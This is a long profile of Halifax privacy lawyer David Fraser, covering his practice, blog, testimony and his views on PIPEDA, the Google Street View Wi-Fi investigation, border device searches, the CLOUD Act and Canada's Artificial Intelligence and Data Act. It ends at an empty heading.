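# David Fraser: Halifax privacy lawyer, blogger and commentator on AI regulation

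## Training, law practice and teaching in Halifax

David T.S. Fraser is a Canadian privacy, internet and technology lawyer and a partner in the Halifax office of McInnes Cooper, an Atlantic Canadian law firm. He also writes the Canadian Privacy Law Blog and teaches at Dalhousie University's law school. People who follow AI regulation are most likely to know him through Bill C-27, a federal bill of June 2022 that combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general AI statute. Fraser commented on both laws. In August 2026, in *Privacy, Online Harms and Lawful Access*, Fraser (2026) predicted another AI bill and bet that the regulator Ottawa now proposes for online safety and privacy would also oversee AI.

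McInnes Cooper lists Fraser's degrees as an honours B.A. from the University of British Columbia (1993), an M.A. from Saint Mary's University in Halifax (1996) and an LL.B. from Dalhousie (1999), and dates his admission to the Nova Scotia bar to 2001. His published biographies don't give the year he joined the firm or the year he became a partner. He was a partner by March 2010, when Digital Nova Scotia published *Privacy and Social Computing* (2010), a notice for a talk he gave to Dalhousie's computer scientists.

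### A new statute and a regulator without fines

Fraser joined the bar in 2001, the year the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) brought much of Canadian business under a federal privacy law for the first time. From January 2001, it covered federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies, as well as the sale of personal information across provincial borders. In 2004 it was extended to commercial activity in general.

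It centres on ten principles, which Parliament took from a voluntary industry standard. A business must make someone accountable for the personal information it holds, identify why it wants the information, get consent, and collect no more than the purpose requires. It must also limit what it later does with the information, keep it accurate and secure, be open about its practices, let people see their own records, and give them a way to complain.

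Canada's constitution gives Parliament power over matters such as criminal law, banking, telecommunications and national trade, and gives the provinces power over property, contracts and most local business. Privacy falls under both, so PIPEDA largely gives way to provincial law within Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, which have substantially similar laws, and each province writes the rules for its own public bodies. Nova Scotia has no such general law for business. A Halifax privacy lawyer therefore works with PIPEDA for companies, a provincial statute for provincial bodies and the federal Privacy Act for federal departments. McInnes Cooper lists all three in its description of Fraser's compliance work.

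The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, oversees PIPEDA. The Commissioner can investigate a complaint or start one, demand evidence, publish findings and recommend changes, but cannot order a company to comply or fine it for breaking the principles. Someone has to go to the Federal Court to get a binding order. The Commissioner also cannot add to the law by publishing guidance. Fraser (2026) made this point in *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* about a code the office released that October, which he said sets out how the Commissioner interprets PIPEDA and creates no new duties.

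This arrangement made work for lawyers because the principles are broad, and in 2001 almost no decisions existed to show what counted as adequate consent or an acceptable purpose. Companies that had never needed privacy advice had to appoint someone, write policies and defend them to a regulator whose main power was to publish its findings. Medical offices were among the organisations that needed help. An early, undated biographical note in *David T.S. Fraser's Privacy Law Resources* describes Fraser as the author of the *Physicians' Privacy Manual* and counsel to a company called National Privacy Services.

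Fraser's practice was never limited to privacy. The biography that Digital Nova Scotia circulated in 2010 also covers trademark applications, patent licences, domain name disputes, software licences and outsourcing contracts. This is typical work for a technology lawyer, and it explains why so much of his later privacy work concerns contracts and products.

The statute has also lasted much longer than governments intended. A federal bill dies if the parliamentary session ends, through prorogation (a formal close on the prime minister's advice) or an election, before both houses pass the bill and it receives royal assent. The government then generally has to begin again. Bill C-11 of 2020 and Bill C-27 of 2022 would each have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, but both died. In late 2026 Fraser was still advising under PIPEDA, which took effect in the year he was admitted to the bar.

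### Clients and their problems

McInnes Cooper, where Fraser is a partner, calls him "one of Canada's leading internet, technology and privacy lawyers" in its promotional profile. According to the profile, he writes compliance programs, reviews privacy policies, negotiates contracts, handles complaints and advises companies after data breaches. He represents people who complain to the Privacy Commissioner as well as organisations facing such complaints. Much of his work is for American and multinational companies that need to know what Canadian law requires of them.

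Some of that work involves reviewing products before launch. The lawyer asks what information a product will collect, why the company wants it, what users will know about it and whether the company could manage with less. Those questions closely follow PIPEDA's principles and are far easier to answer before release than after.

Cloud computing raises a different problem, because the customer's data sits on a supplier's machines, often in another country. PIPEDA does not prohibit this, but the organisation that collected the information stays responsible for it and must use a contract or some other means to secure comparable protection while a supplier handles it. The contract therefore has to settle much of what a statute might otherwise cover, including who can see the data, how the supplier protects it, and what happens when a foreign police force asks for it. Fraser advises both suppliers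 and customers, in government and in business. The outsourcing agreements mentioned in the 2010 biography were earlier work of the same kind.

Fraser's work on police demands is the part of his practice that bears most directly on his public positions. In *My testimony on Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act of 2026*, Fraser (2026) told a House of Commons committee that he advises clients "on the receiving end of orders for customer information". These are usually production orders, which require a business to hand over records about someone else. The business is typically not a suspect, but it still has to work out what the order covers, whether it holds the material, and whether it may tell the customer.

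Fraser has also worked on the other side of such requests. In earlier testimony, he told members of Parliament that he had represented victims of cyberbullying and people whose intimate images had appeared online, as well as service providers. He singled out the case of a 15-year-old girl, which a team at the firm had taken on. The description fits *A.B. v. Bragg Communications*, in which a girl of that age wanted an internet provider to use its customer records to identify whoever had created a fake Facebook profile of her, so that she could seek a remedy. In 2012 the Supreme Court of Canada allowed her to pursue the request without revealing her name.

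On both occasions Fraser told the committee that he was speaking for himself, not his clients. That distinction is proper, but service providers and technology companies pay for a good part of his practice, and they generally prefer narrow demands and few technical mandates. Through the same work, he has learned in detail how the orders operate, which few other witnesses can describe from experience. Both his clients' interests and his experience are relevant to weighing what he says about police access.

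### Google Street View

The best-documented matter in Fraser's practice began with the cars that photograph public roads for Google's Street View map service. According to a Canadian House of Commons committee, then Privacy Commissioner Jennifer Stoddart raised concerns with Google about the cameras through 2009, and the company agreed to blur faces and licence plates in its Canadian images.

The cars were also recording Wi-Fi signals. Google meant to collect the name and hardware address that any wireless network broadcasts to nearby devices. But on networks with no password or encryption, its software also captured "payload data", the content people were sending as the car drove by.

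Newswire.ca's *Google contravened Canadian privacy law, investigation finds*, which carries the Commissioner's announcement, traces the code to 2006, when a Google engineer wrote it under a policy that let engineers spend a fifth of their time on their own projects. Officials from the Commissioner's office later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the engineer included the payload code because the information might prove useful one day. He noticed privacy concerns but judged them "superficial" and did not take them to the company's product counsel, though its procedures required this. A later review also missed the problem. SC Media quotes the Commissioner's conclusion that the reviewers appeared to have checked only whether the program interfered with the one that took the pictures.

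On May 31, 2010, the Commissioner opened three complaints against Google on her own initiative. The complaints, as set out in her preliminary findings reproduced by the House of Commons of Canada, were that Google had collected the data without people's knowledge and consent, without first identifying a purpose, and without limiting collection to what was necessary. Each corresponds to a PIPEDA principle. JURIST's *Canada privacy commissioner finds Google breached privacy laws* (2010) reported that in October she found Google had breached those three principles and a fourth, accountability. The fourth matters most for a company's lawyers because it concerns how the organisation supervises its staff as well as what one program did.

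*Google remedial measures address privacy deficiencies*, PogoWasRight's repost of the Commissioner's follow-up statement, lists the sensitive material collected, including complete e-mails, usernames and passwords, home telephone numbers and addresses, and the names of people with certain medical conditions. The Commissioner thought the collection had likely affected thousands of Canadians, although nobody could establish the full amount of personal information involved.

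The Commissioner recommended that Google improve its privacy training, among other changes. She also wanted a responsible person "at the decision making level", as quoted in ITBusiness.ca's *Google ‘carelessly’ broke Canadian law, Privacy Commissioner says*. Google had until February 1, 2011 to respond. The company said it was "profoundly sorry" and promised changes, including a director of privacy for engineering. The Commissioner later concluded that the measures dealt with the deficiencies she had found. Google paid no fine because she had no power to impose one.

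McInnes Cooper says Fraser represented Google before the Commissioner and regularly advises the company. Because solicitor-client privilege keeps his advice confidential, it would be wrong to credit him with the outcome or blame him for the company's conduct. The firm calls the collection "inadvertent", which is fair to Google's management, which says it did not know, but less apt for the engineer, who wrote the code on purpose. The investigation attributed the incident largely to a lack of proper privacy policies and procedures. Lawyers in such cases answer investigators and settle what the company will change, which takes skill in judging what the regulator will accept.

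### Teaching and professional posts

The firm credits Fraser with teaching three courses at Dalhousie's law school, now the Schulich School of Law: Internet and Media Law, Law and Technology, and Law and Policy for Electronic Commerce. The same three appear in the 2010 biography, so the list is at least sixteen years old. Only Internet and Media Law is clearly current, since Fraser said in August 2026 that he teaches it. The school's *Courses, Requirements & Timetables* no longer lists the electronic commerce course. It still lists Law and Technology, but Canadian Lawyer's *New faculty members will teach courses about property, Aboriginal law* reported that Suzie Dunn would teach that course in 2021–22.

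In his syllabus for *Internet and Media Law*, Fraser (2019) planned twelve Monday classes for the winter term and an open-book exam worth the whole mark. Six classes dealt with the regulation of speech: two on defamation and one each on illegal content, cyberbullying, publication bans and the "right to be forgotten", the claim that people can have old information about them removed from search results. Personal information protection, jurisdiction, electronic contracts and consumer protection had one class each, and AI had none. So the course went well beyond privacy law, covering what governments may require of online platforms some years before Ottawa proposed to regulate AI.

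He has been formally affiliated with the school's Law and Technology Institute since 2002, when it invited him to become an associate. Michael Deturbide and Teresa Scassa founded the institute in the early 2000s to study technology law from a Canadian perspective. Schulich School of Law's *From IP to AI* (2025) names Fraser and Professor Robert Currie as the English editors of the Canadian Technology Law Association's quarterly newsletter. Fraser also sits on the editorial board of the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*, according to McInnes Cooper.

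Chambers, a legal directory, places Fraser in its top band for privacy and data protection across Canada. Best Lawyers, which relies on surveys of other lawyers, has listed him since 2006.

In March 2010 Fraser was both president of the Canadian IT Law Association and chair of the privacy and access law section of the Canadian Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation. He has since left both posts. The IT association, later renamed CAN-TECH Law, lists him as a past president and a former chair of the section. He is also a director of the Internet Society Canada Chapter. The Canadian Bar Association's submissions on federal bills can't be treated as Fraser's own positions unless he has adopted them under his own name.

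## The Canadian Privacy Law Blog, video and media commentary

Fraser's own opinions are easiest to find on his blog, originally called "PIPEDA and Canadian Privacy Law", which he started on January 2, 2004. PIPEDA had begun to apply to commercial activity in general the day before, and Fraser (2004) said he started the blog because privacy law was changing so quickly. He told readers that his posts were neither official statements of McInnes Cooper nor legal opinions.

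A year later, Fraser (2005), in *Happy birthday to PIPEDA and Canadian Privacy Law*, counted 431 posts. He put the total at 2,740 in January 2008 and 3,052 in January 2010, so he wrote about two posts a day from 2005 to 2007 and then slowed to about three a week.

Many posts consisted of a news story, a long extract from it and a sentence or two of comment. In January 2005 Fraser (2005) followed the story of faxes misdirected by CIBC, one of Canada's largest banks, and in April he added a link to the Privacy Commissioner's report. He put more work into his case notes. In the spring of 2004 a Federal Court judge refused to make internet providers identify customers whom record companies accused of sharing music. Fraser (2004) did not discuss the copyright question, but explained that customers could expect their provider to keep their names private, although PIPEDA let the provider release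 those names without consent if a court ordered it.

He also posted slides from his talks, including one to Nova Scotia's criminal lawyers in November 2007 on police access to personal information. His resource page, *David T.S. Fraser's Privacy Law Resources*, linked to Canadian and foreign privacy laws, regulators and official guides. This free material helped his practice. On the resource page, he told readers who wanted legal advice to contact him, and in 2008 he credited the blog with "innumerable media interviews".

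Three of Fraser's ten most-read posts of 2009 concerned police access to internet customers' data. This is part of what Canadians call lawful access, the laws that let police and intelligence agencies obtain data from communications and online services. Fraser remarked that neither lawful access nor social networking had drawn much attention when he began.

### Cameras, cyberbullying and phones

Reporters started asking Fraser for comment in the blog's first year. In November 2004 the CBC asked him about iris scans that let pre-approved travellers skip airport queues. He posted his answer in *Eye scans at airport for U.S.-bound travellers* (Fraser, 2004), writing that people tell surveys they care about privacy but "don't put their money where their mouth is".

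In April 2008, Toronto's transit system was planning many more cameras, and Ontario's privacy commissioner had suggested software that blurs faces but allows the blurring to be reversed. Fraser's best-known remark from this period is partly a paraphrase by Rosie Lombardi of InterGovWorld.com, who reported him as saying that privacy legislation is "ultimately about feelings". In the direct quotation that follows, which Fraser reposted, he says the law is meant to protect "people's sensibilities about unwanted intrusions". He argued that blurring would do little for passengers who didn't know who was watching or where the footage might end up, so the operator had to explain its rules. He also warned that less intrusive cameras would be easier to justify, so a city might install more of them.

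This is a good account of why people dislike being watched, but it covers only part of privacy law. Identity theft costs people money however they feel about it, and Fraser had told CTV five months earlier that businesses needed to secure the information thieves were after. Courts have also treated emotional harm inconsistently. Fraser (2014) reported that a woman in Ontario was awarded $10,000, mostly for annoyance, anxiety and distress, after someone read her legal aid file without permission. Fraser (2019) reported that a Quebec judge had stopped a class action against Yahoo because changing passwords and being embarrassed by spam were ordinary annoyances.

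In October 2012 Amanda Todd, a British Columbia teenager, took her own life after an adult extorted her online and her peers bullied her. Fraser discussed the legal complexities of such cases on CBC Radio's *Day 6* and joined a panel on CBC television's *The National*. Two years later he took a firmer position on a Halifax case. The Criminal Code required the judge to ban publication of the victim's identity because the charge was child pornography, but she had died and her parents were using her name in public. Fraser wrote in the *Chronicle Herald* that the rule normally made sense, but he wanted the province's prosecutors to announce that they would not charge anyone for naming her, arguing that the threat of charges was stifling discussion of sexual assault and cyberbullying.

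That December he gave *Maclean's* a 15-minute interview about *R v Fearon*. The Supreme Court of Canada had just ruled 4–3 that police may search a lawfully arrested person's phone without a warrant. The search must serve an immediate purpose tied to the arrest, such as protecting people, preserving evidence or finding another suspect. Officers should generally look only at recent messages, photos and calls, and they must keep detailed notes of what they examined. The dissenting judges would have required a warrant except in urgent circumstances.

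### Phones at the border

On September 27, 2017, Fraser appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee, this time for the Canadian Bar Association. The committee was studying the privacy of Canadians at airports, at borders and while travelling in the United States. The association's *CBA on privacy of Canadians at airports and borders* (2017) says that he and Cyndee Todgham Cherniak, a customs lawyer, presented a submission prepared by several of the association's sections.

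The dispute was over the word "goods" in the Customs Act. The Act lets border officers examine goods without any minimum level of suspicion, and it defines goods to include documents in any form. The Canada Border Services Agency therefore treated phones as goods. Fraser called this "suitcase law", written before people carried laptops and smartphones, and told the committee that searching devices on that basis was probably unconstitutional.

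The agency answered that its officers did not search phones on a whim. Its policy ruled out routine searches and required "a multiplicity of indicators" that a device might hold evidence of a contravention. Martin Bolduc, a vice-president of the agency, gave examples such as evasive answers or a ticket bought the day before. Officers also had to switch the phone to airplane mode first, so they saw only what was stored on it. Fraser replied that the agency could disregard its policy at any time. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #69 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* records him saying that "you cannot make something constitutional by a policy".

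His argument was weaker when he suggested that the Supreme Court's strong words about phones settled the matter. *Fearon* had allowed some searches without a warrant, and the court had long held that travellers should expect less privacy at a border. Kris Klein, another privacy lawyer at the hearing, told the committee that the courts recognised no expectation of privacy there at all. Fraser thought that the expectation was reduced but that the Charter still applied.

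The committee largely agreed with the association. Its House of Commons of Canada report recommended writing the agency's guidelines into the Customs Act and replacing the "multiplicity of indicators" threshold with the one the association had proposed, "reasonable grounds to suspect". In 2020 the Alberta Court of Appeal held in *R v Canfield* that the search power was unconstitutional because it put no limits on searches of personal devices.

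### Consent for outsourcing

In April 2019 Privacy Commissioner Daniel Therrien announced a new interpretation of PIPEDA that would have affected almost every Canadian business with an outside supplier. A business stays responsible for customer data that it sends to a supplier for processing, which PIPEDA calls a transfer. Guidelines from 2009 treated a transfer as the business's own use of the information. The business didn't need fresh consent, but it had to tell customers that their data might go abroad, where foreign courts and police could obtain it. Therrien's office now considered a transfer to be a disclosure as well, which requires consent.

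The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Supplementary discussion document* (2019) argues that a company discloses a file when it sends it to a supplier, because to disclose something ordinarily means to make it known. It adds that staying responsible for the file does not remove the company's separate duty to get consent. In its *Consultation on transborder dataflows*, the office argued that people should have a say in whether their information leaves Canada. It accepted that consent could sometimes be implied, and that a company need not offer an alternative when the transfer was integral to the service.

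Fraser objected on his blog and then in *The LawBytes Podcast, Episode 11* (2019), an interview with Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa. He argued that PIPEDA uses different words for transfers and disclosures, and that its drafters deliberately chose not to follow the European model, which restricts exports of data to countries without adequate protection. Because PIPEDA never mentions borders, a consent rule for foreign suppliers would have to cover domestic ones too, burdening even a Halifax firm that uses a Halifax payroll service. The rule would also miss some of the exports that worried the Commissioner. An American company operating in Canada could still move its Canadian customers' data to its own servers in the United States, since no second company would receive it.

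That mismatch is Fraser's strongest argument. He also pointed out that banks cannot clear a credit card payment entirely within Canada, so a customer who refused consent would lose the card. The Commissioner had already conceded that some services would be take-it-or-leave-it, and thought people should at least know what they were agreeing to, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. But it does show that the new rule would have added little real choice to the notice companies already had to give.

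Fraser's deeper complaint was about who makes the law. In his view, if the Commissioner thought PIPEDA was out of date, he should have consulted people and taken a proposal to Parliament. Instead, the Commissioner had announced a new interpretation and then asked for comments.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada received 87 submissions, most of them opposed. In September 2019 it announced in *Commissioner concludes consultation on transfers for processing* (2019) that the 2009 guidelines would stand until Parliament changed the law. Fraser got the result he wanted, but the office did not concede the legal point. It said more than one reading was possible and called existing protections "clearly insufficient".

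Within months, the federal and British Columbia commissioners found that AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that handled data for political campaigns, needed consent under Canadian law even where its clients did not. Fraser called this bad policy in *Privacy Commissioner again upends the consensus on transfers for processing*. He argued that a mayoral candidate in Newfoundland, whom no privacy law covered, would take on new duties just by hiring a contractor. He relied on a Federal Court decision involving the insurer State Farm, and disclosed that he had been State Farm's lawyer.

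He made a similar disclosure to Geist about the "right to be forgotten". Therrien had read such a right into PIPEDA, and Fraser was co-counsel for Google in the court case that followed. Google argued that its search engine was not a commercial activity under PIPEDA, that it fell within the Act's journalism exemption, and that forcing it to hide lawful material would breach the Charter. The Commissioner put only the first two questions to the Federal Court, which ruled against Google on both in 2021.

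Facebook had just rejected Therrien's findings about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Therrien thought it "completely unacceptable" that a company could do so, and he wanted the power to issue orders. Fraser answered that PIPEDA deliberately leaves such disagreements to the courts. If Parliament did grant that power, he said, it should separate the people who investigate from the people who judge, as competition law does with its tribunal.

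### Video and the CLOUD Act

By 2022 Fraser was also making YouTube videos and posting the scripts on the blog. He has a podcast, *Privacylawyer*, which carries a notice that the views are his own and not those of his firm or its clients. The Canadian Law Blog Awards, known as the Clawbies, honoured the blog in 2013 and the YouTube channel in 2023, according to the Internet Society Canada Chapter.

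On March 22, 2022, Canada and the United States announced talks on sharing electronic evidence under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law. Fraser released a video on the talks within days. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 124*, Geist (2022) introduced him as one of the first people to draw attention to the negotiations.

Fraser's script for *Canada – US announce beginning of CLOUD Act negotiations* (2022) starts from the rule that a Canadian court order has no force in another country. Many American companies comply anyway. Meta reported doing so for 82% of the 1,110 Canadian requests it received in the first half of 2021. But American law forbids them to hand over the content of messages without an American warrant. To get one, Canadian police must go through Justice Canada, which sends a request to the US Department of Justice. That department reviews the request and applies to an American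 court.

Fraser put the average wait at about two months and said urgent requests moved much faster. But in a 2019 memo quoted in The Logic's *Canada, U.S. attorneys general discussed law to speed up police access*, a senior Justice Canada lawyer called the process slow, resource-intensive and badly suited to digital evidence.

An agreement under the CLOUD Act would let American companies answer a Canadian order directly. It would also work in reverse, so Canada would have to amend privacy laws that bar companies from giving data to foreign police. Fraser supported the basic idea that Canadian police should be able to ask a Canadian judge for evidence about a Canadian suspect, even if the data is stored in California. He wanted the agreement to cover only serious crimes and to stop each country from using it to investigate the other's citizens or residents. He also wanted either government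 to be able to exclude a particular request, and companies to be able to challenge orders. In an October 2019 post, he had argued that Canada should permit, but not require, companies to comply with American orders, and that companies should be able to contest those orders in Canadian courts under the Charter.

These conditions would protect most Canadians from direct American requests, but they do not raise the American standard for obtaining records. Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025), from a University of Toronto research group, points out that American courts often give no constitutional protection to information that people have handed to a company. Canada's Supreme Court has rejected that approach, so American police may need no warrant for records that Canadian police could get only with one. Fraser's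 conditions limit which crimes and whose data an agreement would cover, and they rely on companies to spend money fighting orders on their customers' behalf.

Fraser was more worried about what the Canadian government might attach to the deal. He said that Canadian police had sought warrantless access to personal information for years, and that Canadians should make sure the government did not use an agreement with Washington to give police that access.

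## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, 2022 to 2025

Fraser came to AI regulation because the federal government put it in a privacy bill. On June 16, 2022, Innovation Minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced Bill C-27, which brought back most of the failed Bill C-11 of 2020. The new bill contained a Consumer Privacy Protection Act, a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which had no counterpart in Bill C-11. Anyone who advised companies on PIPEDA had to keep track of Bill C-27, including AIDA.

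Privacy lawyers already dealt with some AI questions. In 2020 the Privacy Commissioner proposed regulating AI partly through PIPEDA, and the new privacy act would have given people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. AIDA went further, because its main duties applied whether or not a system used personal information. Even so, it got little attention at first. In August 2022 the Canadian managing director of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wrote that colleagues were discussing the privacy act far more than AIDA (IAPP, 2022).

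### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA covered private parties that designed, developed, supplied or operated AI systems in international or interprovincial trade. As Charland, Savoie and van den Berg explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), it did not apply to federal institutions. It also left out any product or service under the direction of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

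A company that sold software for ranking job applicants across the country, for example, would first have had to decide whether the software was a high-impact system, using criteria that cabinet would set later by regulation. If it was, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and check that its measures worked. It would also have had to keep records of its reasoning, publish a plain-language description of the system, and notify the minister if the software caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

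Charland and colleagues summarise "harm" as covering injury to a person's body or mind, damage to their property and financial loss. "Biased output" meant output that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

The minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense and require the company to fix any problems the auditor found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it. The minister could also appoint a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate any of these powers to that person.

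A company that broke the main duties faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5% for the worst conduct, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious harm. An individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

A company could not tell from the act alone whether its product was a high-impact system. The government argued that AI was changing too fast for Parliament to settle the details in a statute. It wanted common national requirements that cabinet could fill in after consultation and update without a new act. On his podcast page, Geist summed up the critics' view that regulation was overdue but too much of its substance was still to come. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who had already written about problems in the privacy part, published a separate critique, *AIDA's regulation of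 AI in Canada*.

Civil society groups mostly wanted a broader law. In testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticised AIDA's narrow definition of harm, weak transparency rules and exclusion of national security bodies. *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*, in The Logic, reported that advocates wanted the law to address workers' rights and collective harms, which a definition based on individual losses tends to miss.

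Champagne promised amendments in the fall of 2023 and sent members of Parliament the wording in late November. The new text listed seven classes of high-impact system, covering employment, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation and ranking, health care, courts and tribunals, and policing. It added separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which had come out five months after the bill. Their developers would have to assess and reduce risks before release, describe what the systems could and couldn't do, and try to make AI-generated content recognisable to the public.

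The minister's amendments addressed much of the complaint about an empty statute, but they came almost a year and a half after the bill was introduced. Brad Vis, a Conservative member, complained that they had "completely changed the bill in front of us". Witnesses disagreed about whether to save the bill. Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive, wanted Parliament to pass AIDA with further amendments, while another witness told members in February 2024 that it needed "a complete restart". Vis's remarks and Shee's testimony are on openparliament.ca.

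### Fraser's testimony

Fraser testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on October 24, 2023, when Champagne had not yet sent the wording of his AI amendments. The committee's *Evidence* (2023) for meeting 91 lists him as an individual, and he told members that his opinions drew on his work for clients. His testimony is the clearest record of his personal views on AIDA.

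Fraser spent most of his five minutes on privacy. He thought PIPEDA worked "pretty well as it is" and said Bill C-27 turned it "up to 11". If Parliament wanted orders and large penalties, he wanted an independent body to decide whether a company had broken the law. He had taken the same position in 2019, but he now suggested the Federal Court for that role, because a new tribunal would need years to hire staff and start work.

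Fraser argued that AIDA should be a separate bill with its own study. He called leaving out the government "dangerous", because the government "has guns" and makes decisions about benefits and immigration. He also said that AIDA was open to a constitutional challenge, and that a company already complying with similar European rules shouldn't have to comply twice. He wanted Parliament to remove research and development from the bill, because he thought it posed no real risk to anyone until a product reached the public.

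Only one member, the Conservative Rick Perkins, followed up with him on AIDA. Perkins thought the act amounted to "Trust us; we'll do it all in regulation", and asked why it might face a Charter challenge. Fraser answered by discussing federal and provincial powers rather than Charter rights. He said Ottawa had very little authority over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, or over a small Nova Scotia company adopting an AI system, so a federal act would leave "significant gaps".

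Daniel Therrien, the former Privacy Commissioner whose reading of PIPEDA on outsourcing Fraser had opposed, was more sympathetic to AIDA. He called the act "skeletal" but defensible, because detailed rules could come too early for a technology changing so quickly. However, because the act was imprecise, he wanted its text to recognise fundamental rights, including privacy. He also wanted regulators to audit companies without waiting for complaints, since people rarely know how a company uses their data.

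Therrien's proposals would have required more of companies. Apart from extending AIDA to the government, Fraser's would mostly have narrowed it, delayed it or made it cheaper to comply with. His clients would have welcomed most of his proposals, though that doesn't make him wrong. None of them would have strengthened protection against a private company's AI.

Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais, wanted companies to have more room to use publicly available information from the internet without consent when a new product needed a lot of data. This proposal mattered to AI developers, but she didn't discuss AIDA. Adam Kardash and Khaled El Emam, of the Canadian Anonymization Network, argued that the privacy act set an impossible standard for anonymous data by requiring zero risk that anyone could be identified. They didn't mention AIDA's own duty on companies that used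 anonymised data to build AI.

Fraser's call for a separate bill soon had support on the committee. At the end of November, according to openparliament.ca (2023), members debated a motion to split Bill C-27 into a privacy bill and an AI bill, but the bill was not split.

### The end of the bill and the five lessons

Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025. The Industry committee was still working through the privacy part and had not voted on AIDA's clauses. The loss of the privacy reform along with AIDA partly supports Fraser's case for two bills, but an earlier privacy bill, C-11, had died without any AI law attached.

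On March 3, McInnes Cooper (2025) published five lessons for the next government that tries to regulate AI. The article has no byline, and the repost on Mondaq, McInnes Cooper's *The Demise Of The Artificial Intelligence And Data Act (AIDA)* (2025), also credits only the firm. Fraser may well have contributed to the article, since four of the lessons match his testimony, including the sentence "The government has guns".

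Two other documents from the period also can't be attributed to Fraser. The Canadian Bar Association's *Bill C-27, Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022 (AIDA)* (2024), a letter to the Industry committee, makes many of the same arguments, but it went out in the name of Sinziana Gutio, who then chaired the privacy section that Fraser used to lead. The Canadian AI chapter in The Global Legal Post's *Law Over Borders Comparative Guide* (2022) describes AIDA as potentially the country's first law dedicated to AI, but the publisher's profile of Fraser credits him with a 2025 chapter on data protection and doesn't mention the AI chapter.

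The first lesson is that AIDA promised to align with other countries' laws but didn't. McInnes Cooper objected in particular to "deeming" general-purpose AI automatically high-risk, which it called "radically out of step" with the rest of the world. Champagne's amendments gave general-purpose systems their own category and duties, which is not quite the same as deeming them high-risk.

The European Union's AI Act does much the same. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. On this point Canada was much closer to Europe than the firm suggested, though far from the United States, which had no comparable federal law. The firm is more convincing when it says that similar words with different definitions don't make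 two laws compatible, since a company could have faced two sets of paperwork for one product.

The firm proposes mutual recognition, under which compliance in one country would count in the other. The Bar Association set out a version in which a foreign company would satisfy AIDA by following its home country's rules, if Canada had found them substantially similar. It cited Canada's anti-spam regulations as a precedent, since they exempt messages sent to listed countries if the messages comply with the law there.

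Canada could adopt that rule alone, but it can't make Europe accept Canadian compliance in return. The Bar Association's version would also do little for American developers, because the United States had no similar law. Fraser's version would work better for them, since he would have accepted compliance with European rules wherever a company was based.

### Government and the limits of federal power

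The second lesson is that AI legislation should cover the government. People who dislike how their bank uses AI can switch banks, but they have no alternative to the immigration department. The Bar Association gave the example of temporary visa applications, which officers decide with the help of algorithms. Refused applicants need the Federal Court's permission to have a challenge heard, so errors in the software may never come before a court.

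This is a good argument, but the Bar Association overstated it by calling the government "free from any type of check and balance system". In 2019 the Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. As The Global Legal Post notes, it requires federal institutions to assess the impact of AI before they use it in decisions. But a directive is weaker than a statute, because the government writes it and can change it without a vote in Parliament, and no outside regulator can fine a department that ignores it.

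The exclusion could also have exempted some private suppliers from AIDA's duties, because it covered products under the direction of national security agencies. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association pointed out that these agencies often use AI they buy from companies.

McInnes Cooper added that privacy and human rights laws apply to governments as well as businesses. That's true, but Ottawa has separate privacy statutes for each, so a separate AI law for departments would meet the objection as well as a broader AIDA would.

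The firm wanted the next law to cover "all organizations", public and private, which is hard to reconcile with its third lesson, to respect the limits of federal power. Parliament can regulate how the border or tax agency uses AI, but it has far less power over city police forces and provincial benefits offices, which make many of the decisions that worry the firm.

McInnes Cooper drew the third lesson from *Reference re Impact Assessment Act*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided eleven days before Fraser testified. The court ruled five to two that the main part of a law letting Ottawa review large projects, such as mines, was unconstitutional. Parliament may regulate a mine's effects on federal matters such as fisheries, but the majority thought this law let federal officials judge the project as a whole. The firm concluded that writing "interprovincial trade" into AIDA would not by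 itself give Parliament authority.

That's a fair warning, but the court wasn't deciding how far Parliament can regulate trade. A closer precedent is *General Motors v. City National Leasing*, in which the Supreme Court upheld part of federal competition law in 1989. The court asked whether the law created a general regulatory scheme, whether an agency oversaw it, and whether it dealt with trade as a whole instead of one industry. It also asked whether the provinces could set up such a scheme themselves, and whether the scheme would fail if one of them stayed out.

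AIDA had a reasonable case under that test, because developers sell software across provincial borders and could set up in whichever province had no rules. Parliament could also have defended the offences for reckless and fraudulent conduct under its criminal law power. The case for regulating a small business that used AI within one province was weaker.

AIDA applied only to activity in the course of interprovincial or international trade, so Fraser's own examples, such as a professor doing basic research, might have fallen outside it. That would leave gaps, as he told Perkins, but it isn't a reason for a court to strike the act down. McInnes Cooper proposed that Ottawa and the provinces design a joint scheme through a body such as the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes. That could fill the gaps, but only in provinces that passed the model law.

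### An independent commissioner

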